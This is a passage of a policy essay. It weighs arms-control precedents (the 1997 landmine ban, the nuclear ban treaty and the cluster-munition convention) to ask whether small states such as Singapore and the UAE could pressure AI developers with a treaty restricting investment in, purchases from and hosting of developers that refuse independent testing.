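One objection to such treaties is that no vote can bind a great power that refuses to join. Supporters usually respond by citing the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a ban, as they would fail on autonomous weapons thirty years later. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately. Austria wrote the first drafts, and Norway hosted the final talks, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

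Some countries changed their conduct without joining the treaty. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and by the early 2020s only around a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Egypt and Israel are among the non-members that stopped production. The United States largely stopped using the mines after 1991, and in 2014 President Obama adopted most of the treaty's rules as policy everywhere except the Korean peninsula.

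The American case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. Its restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump relaxed the policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines there on a huge scale. Parties to the treaty can also leave when they feel threatened, as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did in December 2025.

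The treaty banning nuclear weapons has achieved less. At a UN conference in 2017, 122 states voted for it and Singapore abstained. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a weapon because of it. The great powers could manage without landmines, but they regard nuclear weapons as essential to their security. The United States and China increasingly see frontier AI as essential too.

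Many signatories of the mine ban had mines to destroy, so the treaty changed something even before any outsider reacted to it. Serbia has no frontier model to give up, so signing a similar treaty on AI would have no such immediate effect there. Dangerous AI capabilities may also be invisible to everyone except the developer, whereas doctors could count the people injured by mines.

A treaty among small states could still cover what they do have, such as purchases, hosting and investments. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, is a precedent. Several parties, including Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, have also banned investment in companies that make these weapons. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it would stop making them. The investment bans were at most part of the reason, since the company mentioned the difficulty of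 getting American approval for foreign sales, and the US government had recently held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after civilian deaths in Yemen. The US government kept its own stockpile and sent some of it to Ukraine in 2023.

A similar treaty on AI might forbid its parties to invest in, buy from or host the models of any developer that refused independent tests for an agreed set of dangers. The United States would not have to sign it, and a developer could comply without leaving any market. Among the four test cases, Singapore and the UAE could use such a treaty to put financial pressure on developers, since their state-backed funds have led investment rounds in Anthropic, but they also have the most money to lose by signing it.
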